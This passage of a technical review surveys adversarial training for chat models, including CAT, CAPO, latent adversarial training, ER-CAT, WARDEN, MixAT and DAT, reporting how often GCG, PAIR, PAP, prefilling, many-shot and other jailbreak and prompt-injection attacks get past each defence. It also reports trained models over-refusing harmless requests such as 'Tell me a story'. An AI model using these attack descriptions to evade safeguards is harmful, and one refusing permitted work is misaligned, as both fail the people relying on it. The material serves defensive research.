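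Longer suffixes give an attacker more tokens, but they also take longer to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) conclude that a model needs training only on suffixes with a length of order √M to resist a suffix with a length of order M.

Their proof gives an upper limit on a model's error under attack:

error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

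M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and in the attack, N is the length of the original prompt, and d is the number of values in each input. The O means "at most this, times some constant". The last term depends on √M_test / M_train. If an attacker lengthens the suffix from 25 tokens to 100, √M_test doubles from 5 to 10, so the developer only has to double the training length, say from 10 tokens to 20, to keep this term the same.

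This result describes only a rate of growth, and the constants could be large, so it doesn't guarantee that training on 10-token suffixes will stop a 100-token attack. Because it is an upper limit, it also doesn't show that a model trained on shorter suffixes would fail.

The proof also concerns a much simpler system than a chat model. It covers a transformer with one layer and no nonlinear steps, whose "prompt" is a list of numerical examples from a straight-line relationship. The model has to predict the answer for a new example. The attacker adds M examples at the end and shifts the inputs of each by a limited distance. Fu and colleagues further assume that:

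- training minimises an upper limit on the adversarial loss, not the loss itself, and runs for an infinitely long time from a particular starting point
- neither suffix grows faster than the original prompt
- the allowed shift grows in proportion to √d.

They justify the analogy by representing tokens as one-hot vectors, so that replacing one token with another moves the vector by a distance of √2 and resembles a perturbation of limited size. But the attacker in the proof only tries to make the model output a wrong number, whereas someone jailbreaking a chat model wants a particular kind of answer.

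Fu and colleagues tested five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model on GCG suffixes of six lengths from 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked it with suffixes of eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered attack success rates by at least 30% in every case.

When GCG was also the test attack, success rates rose with √M_test / M_train for all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This fits the theory but doesn't establish the square root, because success rates would also correlate with this ratio if longer attacks worked better and longer training suffixes gave more protection. Comparing it with other ratios, such as M_test / M_train, would be a stronger test.

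The pattern was less consistent for four other suffix attacks, and none of them showed a significant correlation for Llama 3. Two rarely succeeded after training, which left little variation to explain. To explain the other two, Fu and colleagues suggest that training on GCG alone may not prepare a model for unfamiliar attacks.

They also tried two attacks that don't use suffixes. Training on 20-token suffixes completely stopped DeepInception, a role-play attack, on both models. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42% against Vicuna and from 71% to 25% against Qwen2.5, a larger drop than with R2D2. Longer training suffixes didn't help further. With 50 tokens, PAIR succeeded 55% of the time against Vicuna and 26% against Qwen2.5.

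The trained models became less helpful. A judge still preferred their answers to those of Davinci003 about half the time or more, but Davinci003 is an OpenAI model from 2022 and a weak baseline for a chat model today.

### Does protection transfer better in larger models?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) returned to classification to study the effect of model size. They made classifiers from two families of text-generating models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews and choosing the more harmless of two conversations. Small models do well on several of these tasks, so the researchers could compare sizes that differ more than a thousandfold.

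Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every IMDB review and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained Qwen2.5 models only up to 7 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples that mixed clean and attacked texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness.

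They then changed the attack:

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack that doesn't use gradients | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of their protection; smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
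| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start | No model was reliably protected |
| Random tokens | GCG | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and by less for larger ones |

Howe and colleagues say that larger models generally cope better with changes in the attack, but their results support this mainly for changes in the attack string's position. Model size had no clear effect on how well protection carried over to the BEAST attack, and smaller models gained more from training on random tokens. Even the result for position varied by task, as the smallest Qwen2.5 model handled the moved string on spam but not on the harder harmlessness task.

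Moving the string to the start of the text defeated the training at every size, although each of these tests used only one training run. An attacker can easily make this change. The models may have learned to ignore odd text only when it comes at the end.

### From these experiments to current chat models

The chat experiments show that training on searched prompts can make small open models from 2023 and 2024 much harder to jailbreak with similar prompts. They don't show whether the protection would extend to a wider range of attacks in today's much larger models. Howe and colleagues found some evidence that it might, but only in classifiers. They also attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with up to 14 billion parameters, which they hadn't adversarially trained, and found that the larger ones resisted GCG better. They attribute this to safety training. Mazeika and colleagues compared chat models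 with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a model family.

Defending against prompt injection needs a different training target. If a web page contains hostile instructions, the model should ignore them and finish the user's task, so refusing would also be a failure. In the closest test here, Howe and colleagues' classifiers compare two passwords and have to ignore everything after the second. GCG could still change their answers by adding text there. Adversarial training made this harder, but the task is much simpler than reading a web page.

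The compute needed for the search also limits how many kinds of attack a developer can include in training. Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size they studied, extra compute helped attackers more than defenders. They suggest that searching over a model's internal vectors, which takes less compute than GCG, could reduce this advantage.

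## Training chat models on continuous perturbations

A search over a chat model's internal vectors can follow the gradient directly, so it takes far less compute than GCG's search over tokens. Some methods perturb the prompt's embeddings, and others perturb the vectors in the hidden layers between the embeddings and the output. Developers hope that either kind of training will also help the model resist attacks written in ordinary text, although the training includes no such attacks.

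### How CAT works

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced a method called CAT. It uses harmful requests from HarmBench, each paired with a harmful answer and the same fixed refusal, and a separate set of ordinary conversations. It works as follows:

1. It takes a harmful request and adds a small perturbation to the embedding of every token. Each token has its own L2 budget, which ranges from 5% to 30% of the average length of the model's embeddings.
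2. It takes ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely, and keeps every perturbation within its budget.
3. It trains the model to refuse the perturbed request and to make the harmful answer less likely.
4. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations, with seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

The search in step 2 aims for a particular harmful answer. The embedding methods for classifiers only looked for a change that raised the loss. CAT's training loss is:

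total loss = −0.5 log p(r | x + δ) + 0.5 log p(h | x + δ) − log p(a | u)

Here x is the harmful request, r the refusal, h the harmful answer, u an ordinary request and a its answer. The three terms serve the same purposes as R2D2's toward, away and conversation losses, but the away term has a different form. If training lowers the probability p of the harmful answer from 0.01 to 0.001, R2D2's version, −log(1 − p), falls only from 0.010 to 0.001. CAT's version, log p, falls from −4.6 to −6.9 and has no lower bound.

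In early experiments with CAT, the away term tended to dominate until models stopped answering ordinary requests, much like the collapse Jain and colleagues saw. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore made the toward and away terms nearly flat below a cut-off. With their usual settings and a one-token answer, these terms have little further effect once the refusal reaches a probability of 61% and the harmful answer falls to 0.7%. They also tried R2D2's version, but found no setting that made a model both robust and useful.

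### How CAPO replaces the ordinary conversations

CAPO, their second method, uses the same search but needs no ordinary conversations. It builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another by a set margin. CAPO minimises:

(m − 1/(2β))², where m = log[ p(r | x + δ) / p₀(r | x) ] − log[ p(h | x + δ) / p₀(h | x) ]

Here m is the margin and p₀ is the original model's probability on the unperturbed request. With β = 0.25, the target for m is 2.

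Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.4. Under a perturbation, the current model gives them 0.1 and 0.8, so m is −1.39 and the loss is 11.5. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.16, m is 2.01 and the loss is almost zero. If training continues until they are 0.9 and 0.01, m is 5.19 and the loss rises again to 10.2. This penalty for overshooting keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so CAPO can train without ordinary conversations.

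### Robustness and refusals

Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. They also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench, such as "Tell me a story", and counted how many the model answered. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
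|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
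| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% | 6.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 6.04 |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |

CAT cut GCG's success rate on every model in the table, but against PAIR it barely helped Mistral and didn't help Phi-3-mini. CAPO reduced the measured success rate of all three attacks on Phi-3-mini to zero, but with only 40 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

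The results for Zephyr with CAT are less clear, because the paper gives PAIR's success rate as 10% in the text and 0% in a chart. Both are far below PAIR's rate against R2D2, which the paper gives as 40% in one place and 60% in two others.

The R2D2 model scored low on harmless requests because it was trained on HarmBench requests, which are mostly commands, and learned to refuse commands in general. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions. Most benchmarks of general ability miss this problem because they leave out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. With the template included, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 multiple-choice exam questions, and Zephyr trained with CAT still refused 217.

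Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the control missing from the R2D2 experiments. Training Gemma with the IPO loss but no perturbations lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for CAPO, so the perturbations produced nearly all the gain. A version with a single search step lowered the rate by 62.5 points but reduced general ability slightly more.

### Perturbing hidden layers

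Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the perturbation deeper into the model. Their method, latent adversarial training (LAT), is meant for failures that developers haven't found. The prompt that triggers such a failure may be very hard to find. But hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than text does, so a search there may set off the same failure without the prompt. The objective is:

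min over θ of E[ max over δ of l(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Here f is the part of the model before the chosen layer and g is the part after it. In embedding training, the perturbation enters before f.

The layers after the perturbation can learn to correct it. The earlier layers run before it is added, so they can only learn to produce vectors that are harder to disturb. Casper and colleagues tried perturbing several layers and kept the one that gave the best results, which was layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa, a text classifier, and layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B.

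The intrinsic-dimension theory of Altinisik and colleagues favours early layers in models that generate text, which agrees with the choice for Llama 2. But the theory favoured the last layer in BERT and RoBERTa, which are similar to DeBERTa, so it doesn't agree with the choice for DeBERTa.

When the classifier had to detect descriptions of injuries, LAT balanced ordinary performance and resistance to human-written attacks slightly better than embedding training did. The area under the curve plotting one against the other improved by 1.1% more with LAT. On Llama 2, LAT was better at making the model forget harmful text from one dataset and about equal on another. The comparison is somewhat biased towards LAT, because the layer could be chosen for LAT but not for embedding training. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and they warn that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer and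 that there is no principled way to set the budget.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) adapted LAT to jailbreaks by searching for perturbations that push the model towards a harmful answer, as CAT does. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own budget, because this usually worked better than perturbing one. They combined these perturbations with embedding training and compared the result with ordinary refusal training on Llama 3 8B. The prefilling attack writes the start of the model's answer, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The figures are attack success rates.

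| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and hidden-layer perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

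This table doesn't separate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers from that of perturbing the embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues did test embedding training alone on Llama 2, where it cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%, leaving little room for the hidden layers to improve on it. Aiming the perturbations at a harmful answer also mattered, since an untargeted version did about as well against some attacks but much worse against others.

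Later researchers have used LAT mainly as a baseline or a starting point. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares its own defence with a version of LAT that perturbs the embeddings and three hidden layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares perturbing layer 4 of Llama 2 7B during training with perturbing its embeddings. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random perturbations to selected hidden layers instead of searching for adversarial ones, then blends the trained model with the original. Fu and Barez's method for rephrased questions is also a form of LAT.

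### Does the embedding space contain every attack?

Supporters of continuous training argue that it should also protect against text attacks. Every token's embedding is a point in the embedding space, so swapping one token for another is one way of moving an embedding. A model that is safe at every point in a wide enough region is therefore safe for every text in that region. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument for hidden layers. They describe attacks there as a relaxation of attacks on inputs, meaning the attacker has fewer constraints, and suggest that training against them could give stronger assurances.

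The logic is sound, but CAT doesn't meet its conditions. As in the classifier experiments, swapping a token probably moves its embedding further than the budget allows. If two embeddings have equal length, the distance between them is within 5% of that length only when their cosine similarity is above 0.998. Even with a budget of 30%, the similarity has to be above 0.95. Few pairs of different words are likely to be that close.

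A wider budget would conflict with helpfulness. If the region around each token were wide enough to contain every other token, the region around a harmful request would contain every prompt of the same length, including harmless ones. A model that refused everywhere in that region would refuse them all. A useful model therefore needs a limited budget, so its training cannot cover all possible text.

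CAT's region also excludes suffix attacks. CAT perturbs the embeddings of tokens already in the request, while GCG adds new tokens, which CAT can't do however large its perturbation budget. A perturbation in a hidden layer may imitate added text better, because a single vector there can carry information from many earlier tokens. But as Casper and colleagues note, some hidden states don't correspond to any real input, so part of the search may cover states that no attacker can reach. *SecPO* (2026) gives the search ten extra token positions, but in its six trials against prompt injection, continuous training did no better than training on ready-made text.

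Even within the embedding space, the protection holds only for perturbations of limited size. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the size limit, the attack broke every model they tried it on, including those trained with CAT and CAPO.

Containment therefore can't explain why CAT helps against GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues instead report that, among Gemma models trained with CAPO, those that better resisted continuous attacks also better resisted GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. But their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models. The result supports a link between the two kinds of robustness but doesn't explain it.

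### Fu and Wang's theory

Fu and Wang, in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), look for an explanation in a system simple enough to analyse. It resembles the one behind the result on short and long suffixes, with an embedding step added. The argument runs as follows:

1. The "prompt" is again a list of N solved examples of a straight-line relationship, followed by a new input to solve.
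2. The model multiplies each input by an embedding matrix and passes the results through one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different tokens.
3. During training, an attacker can move the embedding of each example by up to ε.
4. In the test, an attacker changes the inputs themselves, not their embeddings. This attacker can move each of the last M examples by up to ρ, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix.
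5. The exact training loss is too hard to solve, so Fu and Wang replace it with an upper limit and find the model that minimises that.
6. They then prove a limit on this model's error under the test attack:

error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σ values are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Since the training budget ε appears only in the denominator, increasing it lowers the limit on the error, even though the test attack does not perturb the embeddings.

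The solution in step 5 shows how this happens when each input is a single number with variance 1, the embedding multiplies it by 1, and the prompt has many examples. The trained model then predicts about 1/(1 + ε²) times the correct answer, which is 80% of it when ε = 0.5 and 50% when ε = 1. Training makes the model react less strongly to its prompt, so tampering with the prompt changes its answer less, but ordinary answers also become less accurate.

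The size of the effect depends on how ε compares with the singular values. If the singular values are 1 and 2, the fraction in the bound is 17 with no perturbation, 8.5 with ε = 1 and 1 with ε = 2. With ε = 0.05, the value in Fu and Wang's experiments on chat models, the fraction falls by less than 0.001%. The bound would predict a clear benefit from a budget this small only if the smallest singular value were also very small. The bound also treats the trained embedding matrix as fixed. If a larger ε changes the singular values, the limit could fall by less than the formula suggests, or even rise.

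Fu and Wang share the suffix proof's assumptions, which don't match a deployed model. The model has a single linear layer, training starts from a particular set of parameters, and the attacker only has to make the model output a wrong number. They also require the embedding to have no more dimensions than the input, which is more realistic because a chat model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its embedding dimension.

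Experiments on real models give only weak support for the link between ε and robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues say in their main text that a larger ε made Gemma more robust and less useful, but they describe the opposite trend in their appendix.

### ER-CAT

The bound is lowest when the embedding matrix has no very large or very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT for differences between them:

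β × Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)²

Here σ̄ is the average singular value and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is 2 for singular values of 1, 2 and 3, and 0.02 for 1.9, 2 and 2.1. With a very small ε, the fraction in the bound falls from 98 to 3.7.

Fu and Wang compared this method, ER-CAT, with CAT on six chat models. They measured helpfulness by how often a judge preferred a model's answers to Davinci003's.

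| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
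| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT still protected against GCG in this independent test, and it also cut PAIR's success rate on every model. But it reduced helpfulness much more than the earlier results suggested, especially for Mistral.

ER-CAT produced more helpful models than CAT on Vicuna and Mistral, with similar or slightly weaker protection against GCG. On Llama 2, it reduced the win rate by less than two points and PAIR's success rate from 13.4% to 4.6%. On Llama 3.1, it reduced the win rate by 16 points and barely improved robustness.

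These results don't show that the penalty caused the improvements. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight could by itself make a model more helpful. Changing β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on the two models they tested. They attribute this to the optimiser, which rescales gradients. Training a model with the lower weight and no penalty would show how much the penalty contributes.

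### WARDEN

CAT gives every harmful example in a batch equal weight, so a few requests on which the model still fails can have little effect on the average loss. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, designed WARDEN to give the hardest examples more weight. It keeps CAT's search for perturbations and replaces the average adversarial loss with:

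τ × log( average of exp(loss / τ) )

This leaves out a term that limits how far the weights can move. A smaller τ puts more weight on hard examples. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. The hardest example has 25% of the weight in an ordinary average, 29% with τ = 10, and 71% with τ = 1. WARDEN either learns τ along with the model or recalculates it at each training step.

Zhang and colleagues retrained CAT with its public code and compared it with both versions of WARDEN. The table gives the success rate averaged over four tests: direct requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

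| Model | Original | CAT | WARDEN, learned τ | WARDEN, recalculated τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.3% | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 4.5% |

WARDEN did better than CAT in all eight comparisons, but the gains are small and mostly against GCG. On Mistral, GCG's success rate fell from 32.5% (13 of 40 requests) to 17.5% (7 of 40). A previously released copy of Llama 3 trained with CAT had an average attack success rate of 1.3%, while the retrained CAT copy averaged 6.3%. Two copies trained with the same method can therefore differ by as much as WARDEN's gain. WARDEN also had extra settings that the team tuned for each model.

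The Llama 3 model with the perfect score also refused much more often, answering only 65% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the retrained CAT model.

The original results don't always hold when the baselines are retrained. Retrained CAT left GCG's success rate on Llama 2 at 32.5%, while Xhonneux and colleagues had reported a fall from 42.5% to 5%. CAPO did worse, with retrained Mistral still complying with 67.5% of harmful requests that came with no attack. WARDEN cut this rate to 32.5% and also improved MixAT, which adds text attacks to continuous training. Zhang and colleagues caution that giving more weight to hard examples doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that differ substantially from those in training.

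## Where robustness to continuous perturbations fails to carry over to text

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) can protect a chat model from odd strings of tokens but leave it vulnerable to attacks written in ordinary sentences. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested CAT-trained models against a wider range of attacks and found that rewording a request often got around the training. They then tried to fix this by combining continuous perturbations with text attacks during training.

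### Attacks that still beat CAT

Dékány and colleagues retrained CAT with its public code and measured the success rates of six attacks on 40 HarmBench requests. One of the attacks, PAP, rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, for example by presenting it as part of a security test.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B: original | CAT | Qwen2.5 14B: original | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% | 70.0% | 5.0% |
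| AutoDAN | 22.5% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| Human jailbreaks | 82.5% | 5.0% | 100.0% | 2.5% |
| PAP | 45.0% | 30.0% | 57.5% | 30.0% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 47.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| At least one | 90.0% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 92.5% |

The last row gives the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. If six attacks each break a different 10% of requests, the average success rate is 10% but this share is 60%. The share is a better guide than the average to what a determined attacker could achieve.

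The attacks that CAT stopped add text to the original request but keep its wording, while PAP, TAP and PAIR reword it. CAT trains on perturbed copies of plainly worded requests, so a model may learn to recognise a plainly worded request inside a longer prompt but not the same request reworded. Dékány and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Latent adversarial training had mixed results. For 40% of requests, at least one attack succeeded against a public copy of Llama 3 trained this way. The figure was 67.5% when Dékány and colleagues repeated the training.

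### How MixAT joins the two searches

MixAT starts its continuous search from a text attack instead of a plain request. It works as follows:

1. It takes a batch of harmful requests. Half the time, it replaces them with PAP paraphrases, choosing at random from 40 persuasion techniques.
2. It runs CAT's search for a harmful shift in the embeddings, starting from these prompts.
3. It trains the model on the perturbed prompts with CAT's losses.

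Dékány and colleagues compared this with DualAT, a simpler combination that trains on unperturbed paraphrases in some batches and on perturbed plain requests in others.

Suppose a request is at (1, 0) in a two-dimensional space, a paraphrase is at (4, 4), and the budget is 0.5. CAT trains the model to refuse anything within 0.5 of (1, 0). DualAT adds the single point (4, 4). MixAT adds everything within 0.5 of that point, including a similar paraphrase at (4.2, 4.3).

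Single word swaps lie much further apart than the budget, and real paraphrases probably do too, so the example shows the idea but may not explain the results. As evidence of wider coverage, Dékány and colleagues used a separate embedding model to compare six versions of one request, and found that the perturbed paraphrase was the least similar to the original. One request is too few to show that this holds in general.

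### What each part of MixAT contributes

The table separates the parts of the method. "Fixed attacks" means Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks against the original model and didn't update them. For the last row, they also added some GCG suffixes to the training prompts.

| Training | Zephyr 7B: PAIR | GCG | At least one | Llama 3 8B: PAIR | GCG | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
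| Original | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| CAT | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70.0% |
| DualAT | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| MixAT, fixed attacks | 20.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% |

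Training on paraphrases protects against PAIR but not GCG, and CAT does roughly the reverse. Most of the improvement comes from combining the two, since DualAT, which uses both but doesn't perturb the paraphrases, already cut the "at least one" rate on Zephyr to 22.5%. MixAT also perturbs the paraphrases, which helped further. When Dékány and colleagues varied the share of paraphrases from 10% to 90%, MixAT beat DualAT at eight of the nine settings.

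MixAT trains for fewer epochs than CAT, so Dékány and colleagues also ran CAT on the shorter schedule. At least one attack then succeeded for 75% of requests. Starting only 10% of the perturbations from paraphrases cut this to 22.5%.

The mixture can also weaken some of CAT's protection. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded three times as often against MixAT as against CAT. I-FSJ, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, never succeeded against CAT on Llama 3 but succeeded 8% of the time against MixAT.

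The paper's abstract gives an "at least one" rate below 20% for MixAT and above 50% for earlier defences. MixAT's rate was below 20% on four of six models, but it was 25% on Llama 3 8B and 52.5% on Mistral 7B. Among the earlier defences, the public Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training was an exception, at 40%.

Chance also makes CAT look worse in the main comparison. Dékány and colleagues generated attacks three times against the same CAT-trained Zephyr model, and its "at least one" rates were 70%, 40% and 55%. The table above uses the 70% run. PAIR's success rate varied even more, from 5% to 42.5%. MixAT's rates stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%. A larger test with 240 requests, which left out GCG and the human jailbreaks, gave 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT, so MixAT's advantage on Zephyr is large even without the 70% run.

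Both methods also made models refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that can look harmful, the original Llama 3 answered 98%, compared with 48.4% after CAT training and 40% after MixAT training. Zephyr answered 74% after MixAT training and 50.8% after CAT training, but three MixAT-trained versions that differed only in their random seeds ranged from 62.8% to 88.4%.

### Does training cover too few prompts?

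In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the training prompts. The min-max objective averages over every prompt a model could receive, but training uses only a small sample of them. A better search around each prompt doesn't help if the sample leaves out whole types of prompt. They point to models that refuse an optimised attack but comply when the request is put in the past tense or translated into a less common language.

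To find the missing prompts, they work backwards from harmful answers. Most language models write from left to right, so they can predict an answer from a prompt but can't easily do the reverse. A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. It can therefore keep an answer fixed and fill in a prompt that might have led to it. The method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), works as follows:

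1. It takes harmful answers for 100 HarmBench behaviours and uses LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, to write 1,000 prompts for each.
2. It runs the prompts on the model it is going to train, and another model scores how harmful the answers are.
3. It keeps the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, or 1,600 altogether.
4. It applies continuous adversarial training to these prompts, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary requests.

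Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts approximates training on real ones if the diffusion model is accurate:

| loss on real prompts − loss on generated prompts | ≤ 2Mη

M is the largest magnitude the loss can have. η measures how far the generated prompts differ from real ones on average, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. With M = 5, the two losses can differ by up to 1 when η = 0.1 and up to 5 when η = 0.5.

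Hu and colleagues don't measure η, so the size of the gap is unknown. The theorem also assumes that training uses the diffusion model's prompts without selecting among them, but the experiments used only the 16 most effective in every 1,000, so the bound doesn't apply directly.

They tested DAT on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Best-of-N tries 1,000 copies of a request with random changes, such as scrambled words and altered capitals. Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. "MixAT with GCG" is the public model from Dékány and colleagues.

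| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

On Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests with DAT, 75% with MixAT and 93% with CAT.

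DAT's lead depends on Inpainting, which creates its prompts with the same sampling method that DAT uses for training. The requests differed from those used in training, but this is the test most favourable to DAT. On Llama 3, DAT did slightly worse than MixAT against GCG and PAIR. Hu and colleagues also didn't test past-tense requests or translations, although failures on these motivated their argument.

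Inpainting also gets many tries, since the attack used 1,024 prompts and needed only one to succeed. If the team tried all of them on each request and every try had the same independent chance of success, CAT's 88% attack success rate would correspond to about one success in 480 tries, and DAT's 32% to about one in 2,700. CAT would then fail on most requests despite refusing almost every individual prompt.

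The row for diffusion prompts alone is the clearest evidence on whether coverage can replace the inner search. Training on those prompts without continuous perturbations protected well against Inpainting but left Best-of-N's success rate at 88%. CAT cut Best-of-N's success rate from 99% to zero, so robustness from continuous training carries over to some text attacks, particularly small random edits.

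Training on more prompts per behaviour helped. Inpainting's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 54% with a single effective prompt to 22% with the 16 most effective. But the choice of prompts mattered more than the number. Inpainting succeeded on 61% of requests when the model was trained on the 16 least effective prompts, which is worse than training on a single effective one. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that training must cover the prompts most likely to produce harmful answers. Yet keeping the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts is itself a search for the model's failures, which DAT carries out once before training. The result therefore supports a better search over text as much as it supports wider coverage.

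### Searching for prompt injections in text

*SecPO* tests discrete training against prompt injection. It starts from Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on injections prepared in advance. With this defence on Llama 3.1 8B, similar injections succeed only 1.8% of the time, but when an attacker searches for injections that fool this particular model, the success rate is between 84.6% and 95.1%.

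The new method adapts PAIR to run during training:

1. It takes an instruction and the text it refers to, and hides a second instruction at the start or end of that text.
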